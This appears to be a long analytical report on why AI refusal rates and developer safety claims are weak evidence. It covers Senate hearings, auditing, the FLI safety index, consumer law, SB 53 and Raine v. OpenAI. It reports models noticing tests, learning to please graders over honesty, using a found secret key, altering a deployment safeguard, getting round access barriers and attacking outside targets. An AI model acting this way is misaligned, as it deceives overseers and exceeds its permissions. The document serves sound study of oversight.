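A model that can recognise a test when asked may not notice one unprompted. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from tests of scheming and cheating, depending on the type of test, and in 0.018% of samples from real conversations. The comparison also included tests of mathematics, coding and technical questions, but not ordinary refusal tests. OpenAI builds its Challenging Prompts from real conversations, which may make them harder for a model to identify as tests. Test awareness is therefore a better-documented problem for claims about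 a model's honesty and obedience than for claims about its refusal rate.

OpenAI has some evidence that awareness of being tested does not explain all of Astra's improvement. In its simulation of coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed this awareness in 9.6% of cases and Sol's in 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed it, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. This check works only if a model that recognises a test mentions it in its reasoning, and OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's.

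### Training that teaches a model to please its grader

In training, a model can learn to do what its developer wants or to do what it predicts the grader will score highly. As long as both lead to the same answers, the two kinds of model get the same scores. William Saunders raised this worry in the Senate.

Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to separate the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that was meant to increase its abilities and included no safety training. They further trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded completing the task, while OpenAI's leaders valued honesty. The other learned the reverse.

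They then put each copy in a situation where it had promised a supervisor to be honest and could complete a coding task only by breaking the promise. If a model cared only about its developers' wishes, it would break the promise more often when it believed that OpenAI's leaders wanted the task completed. A model that followed the grader would do the opposite:

| Version of o3 | Broke promise when grader was said to reward completion | Broke promise when grader was said to reward honesty | Gap |
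|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each percentage comes from about 300 trials. The later version's behaviour depended heavily on what it predicted the grader would favour, and its written reasoning often stated the choice explicitly. Across 14 coding tests, the tendency to follow the grader's preferences over those of users or developers also generally grew as training continued, though the strength of the trend varied between tests.

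If a model refuses harmful requests only because it expects a grader to reward refusals, its refusal rate could be very high in tests and much lower when it expects no grader. Russell warned of this in 2023, and Højmark and colleagues showed that training can make a model more prone to it.

The researchers studied versions that OpenAI did not release, and safety training might have changed the result. They measured promises and coding habits, not refusals. They also trained false beliefs into the models, and suspected that the documents had made honesty more prominent in general, because both copies of the earlier version broke promises less often afterwards. The study gives developers a strong reason to check for this tendency in finished products, but it can't show how many of today's refusals depend on it.

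### Long conversations

Most published refusal rates describe a single reply, but people can talk to a chatbot for hours. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), its response to "recent heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT during acute crises, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) reported that harmful content the safeguards would normally block might then get through.

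Even if the safeguards did not weaken, a long conversation would give a model more chances to fail. If every reply had an independent 1% chance of being harmful, a conversation with 40 replies would have a 33% chance of containing at least one harmful reply. OpenAI's admission is more serious because it means the chance of failure per reply can itself rise as the conversation continues, and a test that uses only short exchanges would not detect that rise.

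OpenAI reported considerable progress that October, after working with mental health experts. According to The Decoder, the share of acceptable responses rose from 77% to 91% on suicide and from 50% to 97% on emotional dependence. OpenAI also said the updated model was more than 95% reliable in longer and more difficult conversations. The risk this implies depends on whether the rate applies to conversations or to replies. If 95% of conversations contained no failure, one in 20 contained a failure. If 95% of replies were acceptable and failures were independent, a 20-reply conversation would have a 64% chance of including a bad reply.

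OpenAI was still working on the problem in May 2026, when it published *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, about risks that emerge gradually. By the time it released GPT-6 Astra that September, it was using another program to play a difficult user over a long conversation and checking every reply. It reported that Astra did better than Sol on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. These tests are much closer to the situations in which people came to harm, but OpenAI warned that their error rates don't represent average use either.

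### What refusal tests never measured

OpenAI's tests of disallowed content cover subjects such as hate, harassment, sexual content, self-harm, violence and help with wrongdoing, and its fixed set of jailbreaks covers violence, biology and cybersecurity. These tests start with a request the model should refuse. OpenAI has since added conversations in which no single message reveals a dangerous intention, but a chatbot can also harm someone whose request is innocent.

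Petrova and Burden (2026), in *The Missing Red Line*, tested how chatbots behave when a company instructs them to sell. They ran eight models through 32 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law, travel and retail, each with five sets of standing instructions. These ranged from instructions with no commercial aim to ones that made revenue the only measure of success and directed the model to leave out caveats that might put off a buyer. One model played the customer, and another scored the answers from 1 (protecting the customer) to 10 (full compliance with harmful instructions).

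With neutral instructions, the average score was 1.08. Under the strongest instructions, six of the eight models scored 7 or more, which the researchers classed as a catastrophic failure, in 17% to 41% of cases. Grok 4.1 told a customer on blood thinners that a supplement had no known interactions. GPT-5.2 failed catastrophically in 2% of cases and Claude Opus 4.5 in none, so training can evidently prevent most of these failures.

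The customers were simulated, and few companies would write such blunt instructions. Claude Opus 4.5 also judged its own answers, though human raters largely agreed with its scores and the researchers found negligible bias towards Claude. There were some bad cases under neutral instructions despite the low average, and one of the worst conversations the researchers published took place under instructions to put the customer's safety first. None of these failures would lower a refusal rate, because the customers had not asked for anything forbidden.

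Refusal rates also don't measure whether an agent will exceed its instructions, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face's systems. A model could refuse every harmful request and still do this while carrying out a permitted task.

In OpenAI's simulation of its staff's coding work, Astra received 34 flags in 54,218 tasks, or about one in every 1,600, for behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. Sol received 73. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it found a secret access key and used it to read messages without asking permission. In another, it altered a safeguard that restricted which code could go live. OpenAI cautioned that these results are a better guide to risks inside the company than to how agents used by the public will behave.

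In a separate test of how models react to barriers such as being denied access, Sol looked for a way around them in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. This is good evidence of improvement, particularly because OpenAI built the test after it finished training Astra. A 19% failure rate would still be unacceptable for requests about weapons, though most of the situations in the test were low-stakes.

Results from one agent test can also fail to predict results from another. Astra never attacked the decoys in OpenAI's hacking test, but the AI Security Institute placed it in simulated hacking exercises where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra went beyond the exercise and took malicious actions against outside targets, such as trying to slip harmful code into software that other people use. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the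 internet, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. The institute found that Astra did this more often than previous OpenAI models, even though OpenAI had rated it better behaved than Sol in its own tests.

Astra often considered that the institute's exercise might be a simulation, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in it. If Astra attacked only when it had correctly identified the targets as fake, the result would be much weaker evidence of danger. But the institute noted that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going beyond their instructions. The institute was still running experiments to find out how much Astra's suspicion had affected its behaviour.

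## Whether lawmakers and the public heard the stated limits

Developers' defence that they disclosed the limits of their safety training holds only for people the warnings reached. OpenAI put its most candid account of jailbreaks in GPT-4's system card, a long technical document. Far more people probably learned about GPT-4 from the Senate hearing of 16 May 2023, or from news coverage of the hearing, than from the system card.

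In his opening statement, Altman told senators that GPT-4 was more likely to answer helpfully and truthfully, and to "refuse harmful requests than any other widely deployed model of similar capability", according to Hendrix's transcript. This comparison is narrower than it sounds, because few models in May 2023 were both widely deployed and about as capable as GPT-4. The refusal figures OpenAI had published compared GPT-4 with the company's own GPT-3.5, not with rivals' models.

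Altman did not read aloud the 99% refusal rate in his written testimony or the caveat that followed it. His next spoken sentence began with "However", but he used it to say that government regulation would be critical to reducing the risks of "increasingly powerful models", not to qualify the claim.

### What the news reports repeated

A sample of 11 news reports on the hearing gives some idea of what reached the public, but it isn't random. An editor suggested three of the reports, and the other eight came from three web searches. Two of those searches used the words of Altman's claim, so reports that repeated it should be more common in the sample than in the coverage as a whole.

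| What readers were told | Reports out of 11 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 refuses harmful requests more than comparable models | 2 |
| OpenAI spent more than six months testing GPT-4 | 2 |
| AI could "go quite wrong" | 5 |
| People can get around GPT-4's refusals | 0 |

The two stories that repeated the claim about refusals were Zahn (2023), *OpenAI CEO warns Senate*, for ABC News, and the New York Post's *ChatGPT's Sam Altman tells Congress to stiffen AI rules* (2023). Both followed the claim, as Altman had, with his call for regulation. Zahn also mentioned concerns about bias, misinformation and other harmful responses, and the Post noted that critics had complained about ChatGPT's false statements. Both stories therefore included caveats, but a reader would not have learned from them that GPT-4's refusals could be defeated.

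Some of the other reports passed on broader assurances. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman calls for increased AI regulation in Senate hearing* (2023) said OpenAI had delayed GPT-4 for more than six months to ensure its reliability, and mentioned no limits to what the testing could find. Torres, in *OpenAI CEO Testifies on AI Safety and Ethics at US Senate Hearing*, quoted Altman's assurance that OpenAI worked to build safety into its systems "at all levels". She balanced it with a warning about the "inherent unreliability of current systems" from Gary Marcus, a scientist and industry critic who testified beside Altman. GeekWire (2023) printed ChatGPT's summary of Altman's statement, which included the six months of testing but left out the claim about refusals.

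Altman's most quoted warning was much more general: "If this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong." It appeared in both reports that repeated the refusal claim, and in CBS News' *Father of ChatGPT* (2023), Tech Brew's *OpenAI CEO to Congress* (2023) and Al Jazeera's *Five key takeaways from OpenAI’s CEO Sam Altman’s Senate hearing*. DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony* (2023) also concentrated on risks and regulation. An Associated Press story by O'Brien (2023), *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems*, was published as the hearing opened, so the lack of any mention of refusals in it means little.

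Most of the 11 reports ignored OpenAI's claim about refusals, and the two that repeated it also carried alarming quotations, so this coverage is little evidence that the press spread OpenAI's safety claims uncritically. But none of the reports explained what a jailbreak was.

### What Altman warned senators about

Altman's spoken warnings also suggest that he did more than reassure the Senate. He said his worst fear was that the AI industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and named the manipulation of voters as one of his greatest concerns. He described current systems as "relatively weak and deeply imperfect". When Senator Jon Ossoff asked about children, Altman cited OpenAI's age rules, then volunteered that people "get around those safeguards all the time".

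That last remark wasn't about refusals, though, and most of the others were about AI in general or models that did not exist yet. Altman said that the benefits of the tools OpenAI had already released "vastly outweigh the risks". A senator could have believed all of his warnings and still assumed that GPT-4 reliably refused dangerous requests.

Marcus made the bluntest statement about existing products, telling the senators that "we cannot remotely guarantee that they're safe". He summed up the big technology companies' preferred plan as "trust us" and asked why anyone should. The senators therefore heard that current systems had serious limits, but mostly from a critic rather than the developer.

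### What the senators asked in May

Senator Mazie Hirono took up the claim about refusals most directly. She asked Altman what he considered a harmful request, and he gave violent content, content that encourages self-harm, and adult content as examples. He said OpenAI refused all adult content because it could not reliably separate the harmful kind from the rest.

Hirono called these the more obvious cases and raised a harder one, a fake picture of Donald Trump being arrested that had spread widely online. Altman suggested requiring labels on generated images. Marcus said she had found the central scientific problem. He said developers collect examples of harmful content and check whether a new request resembles them, but "that's not broad enough", because the system doesn't understand harm. Hirono had raised a real limit on what the training covers, but she didn't ask how often it fails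 on the things it does cover.

Amy Klobuchar told Altman that she had asked ChatGPT for a tweet about long lines at a polling place in Bloomington, Minnesota, and that it had directed voters to an invented address on Elm Street. Altman replied that the model refused to generate some things, but he put more weight on monitoring, which could detect someone producing such tweets in bulk "even if generating one tweet is okay". He described layered safeguards fairly, and in doing so acknowledged that refusals alone would not protect an election.

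Chris Coons asked how OpenAI decides that a model is "safe enough to deploy", which is the most important question for any claim that harmlessness training is sufficient. He also asked whether constitutional AI would work better than training a model on examples of harmful content. Altman said that a model had to meet "a bar of safety", and that OpenAI had spent more than six months after training GPT-4 looking for harms and "deciding also what the standards were going to be".

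That answer suggests OpenAI was still choosing its standards while it tested the finished model. If so, the company could have set them with some idea of whether GPT-4 would meet them. There may have been good reasons for this, since nobody had released such a model before and the tests were new. Coons was short of time, so he steered Altman back to constitutional AI, was told that RLHF was another way of giving a model values, and moved on to the next witness.

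A question from Senator Alex Padilla gave Altman a chance to mention another published limit. OpenAI had acknowledged in its system card that it had designed and tested its safety measures mostly in English. Padilla was worried that most research on fairness harms had concentrated on English, and that social media companies had neglected moderation in other languages. He asked how OpenAI was ensuring "language and cultural inclusivity". Altman answered mainly about performance, saying that GPT-4 was now fairly good in many languages and that OpenAI had worked with Iceland's government on Icelandic. He also said the company wanted to gather values from around the world. This answered the question Padilla asked, but Altman didn't mention that the safety work had been mostly in English, the fact most relevant to the senator's concern about harm.

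The word "jailbreaks" came up once, in passing, when the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, asked Marcus about self-aware AI. Marcus answered the part about self-awareness. No senator asked Altman how people got around GPT-4's refusals or how long it took them.

The written caveats received almost no discussion at the hearing, which was mostly about other topics, including jobs, copyright, local news, privacy, elections and a possible licensing agency. That is understandable at a first hearing on an unfamiliar technology, with each senator limited to a few minutes.

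### What they did with Amodei's caveats in July

Amodei was more explicit about the limits of his company's training before the same subcommittee two months later. According to Hendrix's transcript of the July hearing, he repeated aloud his written admission that Anthropic's measures were far from perfect. He told Blumenthal that Claude's constitution included a principle against generating misinformation, but "it doesn't mean the model will follow the principles". He also told Josh Hawley he wanted to emphasise "over and over again" that the methods were not yet perfect.

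This would have been clear to everyone in the room, but Hawley was not very interested in how well the training worked. "I'm not sure exactly what that means," he said of telling a model not to produce misinformation, and he asked whether Anthropic also told its model not to help massive companies make a profit. Google had invested in Anthropic, and Hawley argued that what counts as ethical would depend on who controlled the technology. That objection would apply even to a model that followed its principles perfectly.

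Hawley also attacked the use of human labour in safety work. He cited a Wall Street Journal article about contractors in Kenya who had screened descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for ChatGPT, for average pay of between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour. OpenAI said it had believed they were earning more than $12 an hour. Amodei replied that constitutional AI reduced the need for such work but did not eliminate it. He was citing his company's training method as evidence of responsible employment, which has little to do with the product's safety.

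Blumenthal treated safety testing as a sign of danger. He noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had both tested whether their models could copy themselves, and concluded that the companies "share the concern" that AI might get out of control. He then asked whether the law should require a way to shut such systems down. Amodei agreed that it made sense, and said he expected developers to test a model and wrongly think it was safe at least once, and perhaps repeatedly.

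Blumenthal also compared Anthropic's use of leading biosecurity experts with another company's use of graduate students for the same task. Both companies could call this red-teaming, and he took the difference as proof that "voluntary non-specific commitments are insufficient". Feffer and colleagues criticized the term on much the same grounds the following year. So at least one influential senator understood that a company's claim to have red-teamed a model was little evidence of the quality of the work.

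### When caution builds trust

In May, senators seem to have been reassured, if at all, more by Altman himself than by GPT-4's refusals. Cory Booker told Altman that he believed in his values. Blumenthal sensed a "genuine and authentic" willingness to take part in regulation. Even Marcus, who sat beside Altman, said he could see how sincere Altman's fears were.

Axios (2023) reported that around 60 members of Congress had dined with Altman the night before the hearing and questioned him for more than two hours. Anna Eshoo, who co-chaired the congressional AI caucus, called him "so forthcoming" afterwards and said there was nothing menacing about him. The New York Times, in a passage reprinted by OODA Loop, described deep unease about AI at the hearing but said it "did not extend to Mr. Altman".

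Judging by these reactions, Altman's frank warnings may have made him more persuasive. Tech executives usually came to Congress to defend their products, but he asked for rules. Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies pleading with the Senate to regulate them. Senators may have reasoned that a man so open about the dangers could be trusted to handle them. Or they may simply have liked his answers on licensing, since several already wanted an agency.

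GPT-4 itself may have a similar effect, since OpenAI's early studies suggested that its hedging could make people trust it too much. The company also warned in the system card that people might pay less attention to hedges and refusals over time.

The card gives no sample sizes or methods for these studies, so they are a reason to investigate the effect but don't prove it exists. A hedge could just as easily prompt a careful reader to look something up. If the effect is real, it is a problem for harmlessness training, because someone who sees a chatbot decline a dangerous request may conclude that whatever it does answer must be safe.

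Altman raised a related worry at the hearing. He told Blumenthal that users were fairly sophisticated and knew they had to check what a model told them, but he feared they would do less of their own thinking as models improved. A simple calculation shows how this could happen:

mistakes that slip through = share of answers that are wrong × share of answers left unchecked

Of the 11 news reports, only GeekWire's passed on the warning that a more accurate product can leave its users worse informed if they check its answers less often. In a made-up example, a model is wrong 10% of the time and users check 80% of its answers, catching every mistake in the ones they check, so they miss mistakes in 2% of all answers. If a better model is wrong only 5% of the time but users check just 40% of its answers, they miss mistakes in 3%.

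### Effects on opinion and votes

No study seems to have isolated the effect of developers' safety claims on public opinion or on votes in Congress. Surveys can measure how many people trust AI companies, but not how much of that trust or distrust comes from hearing about refusals and red-teaming, because people's answers will also reflect their views on jobs, privacy, hacking incidents and the companies' owners.

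An experiment could get closer. Researchers could randomly assign people to read a claim like Altman's by itself, the same claim with a vague caveat, the claim with a failure rate and an example of a working jailbreak, or no claim at all. They could then ask everyone how safe the product is. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares in two groups who call the product safe. This gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a rise from 50% to 55%, researchers would need about 1,560 people per group, or more than 6,000 for all four. That is affordable for a company with a billion users, and it would be the most direct test of whether caveats like OpenAI's correct the impression left by its headline figures.

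Votes are harder to study because there are few legislators and nobody can assign them to hear different testimony. The senators' next actions don't suggest that they were reassured. By the July hearing, Blumenthal and Hawley had introduced a bill to deny AI companies the legal immunity that protects social media platforms from many lawsuits. Hawley doubted that the Senate would act on it or anything else, citing a long record of talk about big technology companies that produced no legislation. Axios noted in May that Congress still hadn't passed a basic online privacy law. Congress had failed for years to regulate technology companies it openly distrusted, so it could have left AI unregulated even if refusal rates hadn't reassured it.

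The contrast with 2025 supports the same conclusion. Altman said little about safety when he returned to Congress that May, yet Fortune described his audience as "largely friendly and deferential".

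## Whether outsiders can check a safety claim or punish a false one

A senator who doubted the 99% refusal rate Altman cited in 2023 had no way to test it, because OpenAI held the prompts, wrote the policy that defined a correct refusal and chose what to publish. Since then, a small auditing field has developed around the leading developers, California has passed a law against misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and bereaved families have sued OpenAI.

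### What it takes to check a number

An outsider trying to reproduce a refusal rate first needs the original test requests, because new ones may be easier or harder and give a different result. But if the whole set is published, developers may train on it, even by accident, which can make later results unreliable. An auditor can avoid this problem by seeing the requests in confidence and adding some that the developer has never seen.

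The testing itself takes little work. If a model fails 1% of the time, the chance that it gets through n independent requests without a failure is 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% at 299 requests. An outsider who draws 299 requests at random from a large test set and finds no failures therefore has good evidence that the failure rate is below 1%. A senator's staff could have arranged this test within days if OpenAI had given them the prompts and its scoring rule.

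The scoring rule matters because even small grading errors can swamp a low failure rate. Suppose a model truly fails on 1% of requests, and its grader catches every failure but also marks 2% of the safe answers as harmful:

measured failure rate = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02 ≈ 3%

A company with this grader would report three times as many failures as a rival with an identical model and a perfect grader. An outsider needs the written rubric and a sample of graded answers to tell that the difference comes from the grader.

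The outsider also needs access to the version that customers use, including its filters and standing instructions. Claude Fable 5.1 failed far more often through the programming interface than on Anthropic's consumer site, so an auditor who tested one could badly misjudge the other. Even a correct result can go out of date when the developer changes a filter or gives the model a new tool.

Because a red-teaming result has no single number to reproduce, an outsider would want the transcripts, the testers' skills and hours, a list of the active safeguards, and an account of what the developer fixed. The most useful check is then to retry the successful attacks on the released product.

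Outside evaluation doesn't help the public if the developer can suppress bad results. If a company hires five evaluators to examine a mediocre model, and each has an independent 30% chance of writing a favourable report, the chance of getting at least one is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. The company can then publish the favourable reports and withhold the rest.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed a scale for how much confidence an audit deserves. They define an audit as outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, based on deep and secure access to information that isn't public. The scale has four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

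| Level | What the auditor can see | Duration | Feasibility in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of a model, with filters on or off, and a little internal information | Weeks to a few months | Achievable, with early pilots done |
| AAL-2, moderate | Deeper access to systems, internal safety documents, interviews with staff | Months at least | Expected in early to mid-2026 |
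| AAL-3, high | Full access to the models and authority to examine any concern | Several years | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4, very high | Everything needed to detect active deception by the company | Continuous | Not yet feasible |

An auditor at the first level could run its own tests for dangerous abilities and try some jailbreaks. At the second level, it would also rerun a sample of the company's internal evaluations to confirm that staff had run them as described, which is the check needed to verify a published refusal rate. It would use statistical signatures to confirm that the model it had examined was the one on sale.

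The two lower levels are much better at catching mistakes than fraud. An auditor might notice that a company had miscounted its refusals, but could easily miss a bad test result the company had deliberately hidden. Auditors could rule out serious deception only at the fourth level, and nobody yet knows how to carry out such an audit.

At the end of 2025, most practice fell below even the first level, AAL-1. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. Evaluators with more access worked under confidential contracts, and developers could influence the timing, the scope and what was published. Some system cards did not name the evaluators. Assessments usually covered a system at a single point in time, and companies often updated their systems without letting anyone reassess the risk. The researchers considered the evaluator METR's review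 of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models one of the few assessments to reach AAL-1.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to assess whole companies, because an audit of a single system can be accurate but misleading. A developer runs many systems, including research models, versions made for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor can correctly find that the flagship chatbot is well controlled without examining a riskier system elsewhere in the company.

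Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit if more companies bought audits. This is a reason for some caution about how much auditing they recommend, but less of a reason to doubt their account of current practice, which is unflattering to their own field.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Auditing became more prominent in September 2026, when Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to increase model capabilities more slowly. To make a slowdown verifiable, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams and a right to publish their findings.

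More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including Stuart Russell and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to have full editorial control, direct contact with company boards, and no payment that depends on their findings. Under their conditions, companies could ask for redactions only for a limited time and on narrow grounds, such as security or customers' privacy. They also wanted protection from lawsuits and secure funding for evaluators who reach unflattering conclusions.

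In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team what it calls employee-like access. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, and SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture are also evaluators. Anthropic says it can't publish all its safety evidence because some would help malicious users or competitors, so it wants outsiders to examine the evidence and report their conclusions. This is far better than asking readers to trust a system card, though its value depends on what METR publishes.

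Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, doubts that such arrangements will stay independent. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that auditors who get a desk and go to staff drinks find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. He also objected to Anthropic's right to redact proprietary and security-sensitive material. Amodei has said the company could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable, but Lilian Edwards, a professor of internet law, expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

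Two parts of Chiodo's advice are in tension. He also told Krywko that auditors primarily need access to people, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. Auditors can hardly learn how a company works without getting to know its staff. Accountants deal with a similar problem by disclosing conflicts of interest and limiting their other business with clients, but those rules have failed to prevent some scandals.

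A model may also behave differently for an auditor. In August 2026 the research nonprofit Transluce reported that leading models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be, even when the task is the same. The effects were small on average, but answers to AI company employees tended to be more cautious. An auditor with a staff account might therefore see slightly better behaviour than the public does.

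### The 2026 safety index

Outsiders can also compare what developers disclose. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The evidence, collected up to 3 June, came from public documents, news reports, test results and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts graded each area, and the institute averaged their marks.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Existential safety | Information sharing |
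|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | F | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | D- |

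"Existential safety" covers plans for keeping control of AI that could threaten humanity's survival. The letter grades exaggerate some gaps. OpenAI fell from a C+ the previous winter, but its score of 2.28 was only 0.02 short of another C+.

The reviewers found that reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match the companies' commercial conduct or what they sought from legislators. They concluded that stated commitments were an unreliable guide to practice. They also noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels, and that some of the companies' safety frameworks lacked independent audits.

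The institute isn't neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out that it has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Russell was one of them. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, said the companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". A panel with a different outlook might well have given higher marks, especially for existential safety, where the reviewers judged plans for a danger that many people consider remote.

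That outlook explains the low grades across the industry better than it explains the companies' ranking, which probably depended more on their willingness to disclose. Axios reported that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey and took the bottom four places. Their silence may reflect weak safety work, but it also gave the reviewers less to credit. Mistral objected that the method penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add their own controls.

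The index helps someone verify a safety claim mainly by showing which companies have published enough to be worth checking. The reviewers did not inspect the companies' internal records or repeat their refusal tests, so a B+ for information sharing is weak evidence that the information is right.

### Deceptive claims under US consumer law

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act is the main US federal law against deceptive marketing. Under the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) 1983 policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that a company intended to mislead. Companies also need a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it.

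The FTC judges an advertisement by its overall impression, so an accurate sentence can still be deceptive, and a warning in a separate document generally won't correct a misleading headline. OpenAI would have had a weak defence if it had advertised GPT-4 as impossible to misuse and mentioned jailbreaks only in the system card. It actually advertised an 82% reduction "on our internal evaluations". To win a case over that claim, the FTC would probably have to show that reasonable customers took it to mean something false, for example that few jailbreaks would work.

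Companies take more legal risk when they advertise specific figures than when they make vague claims. In April 2025 the FTC announced a settlement with Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The commission alleged that independent testing showed 53% accuracy on general writing. The settlement barred Workado from making such claims without reliable evidence. Courts tend to treat vague boasts as puffery, which no reasonable buyer relies on. A developer that publishes a refusal rate therefore takes more legal risk than one that promises to "red-team relentlessly", as Altman did in 2025, although the refusal rate is much more useful to the public.

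The FTC can also demand information. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots' effects on children. The FTC can use such orders to get records that a voluntary auditor might never see, but it doesn't have to publish them.

Testimony to Congress isn't advertising, but a witness who knowingly makes a material false statement can commit a crime. A prosecutor would have to prove that the witness knew the statement was false. There is no such evidence about Altman's 99% figure.

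### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, prohibits developers of the models trained with the most computing power from making a "materially false or misleading" statement about catastrophic risk from those models or how they manage it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, and they may not mislead the public about whether they follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

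The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through means such as help with biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control. A false claim about how reliably a chatbot refuses to explain nerve agents could meet that definition, but one about hate speech or conversations with a suicidal teenager almost certainly would not. Brundage and colleagues similarly classify emotional dependence on AI and the facilitation of self-harm as outside the law's scope.

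SB 53 also exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. This protects a company that tested honestly but missed a fault. Without the exemption, developers would have good reason to say as little as possible. But the attorney general would need internal records to show that a company had doubted its own claim, and the law does not require independent audits that might produce them.

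In February 2026 a watchdog group, The Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI treated as High risk for cybersecurity. The group alleged that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, and that the company had released it without them. OpenAI denied this and said the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods, but it conceded that the wording was ambiguous. The Midas Project could not enforce the law itself, because only the attorney general can bring a case under it.

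Press accounts of California's suit against OpenAI over its escaped agents emphasise the agents' actions rather than the company's statements, which would be the basis of a case under SB 53's rule on misleading statements.

### *Raine v. OpenAI* and later suits

Most people who say a chatbot harmed them do not need to prove that its developer lied. They can argue that the product was defective or that the developer was careless, and use the developer's safety statements as evidence of what it knew.

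Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in a California state court in August 2025. Their son Adam had died by suicide that April, aged 16, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. They alleged that the chatbot had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and given him information about methods. Their claims included defective design, failure to warn, negligence and violation of California's unfair competition law.

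The Raines alleged that OpenAI had cut short its safety testing of GPT-4o to launch ahead of Google, which would undermine the claim that the company took care. They also alleged that OpenAI's own moderation system had flagged hundreds of Adam's messages for self-harm and that no one stepped in. If so, the company failed to act on a danger its own safeguard had detected, and a refusal rate would not have revealed that failure.

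In October the family amended the complaint to allege that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its rules on self-harm. They say it replaced an instruction to refuse such conversations with one to keep talking. OpenAI may have had an innocent reason for the change, since an abrupt refusal could leave someone in distress more alone. The family's case is stronger if the chatbot also supplied information about methods as it kept talking.

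Matthew Raine testified to the Senate that September that, on the day Adam died, Altman had argued in a public talk for releasing AI systems and learning from feedback while the stakes were "relatively low". This is the reasoning behind iterative deployment, and the Raines' point was that the stakes had not been low for their son.

OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer of November 2025. It said that Adam had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms, which required parental consent for users under 18 and prohibited attempts to bypass safeguards. It also said that the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had been at risk long before he used it. The argument resembles the liability rule Altman had proposed to senators, which took account of users' attempts to bypass safeguards. This argument is harder to make about a distressed child than about a criminal, particularly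 since OpenAI admitted on the day the family sued that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations.

The complaint and the answer give competing accounts, and neither establishes what happened. But according to Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's previous index thought OpenAI's approach to such cases was wrong and advised the company to "act less adversarially toward alleged victims".

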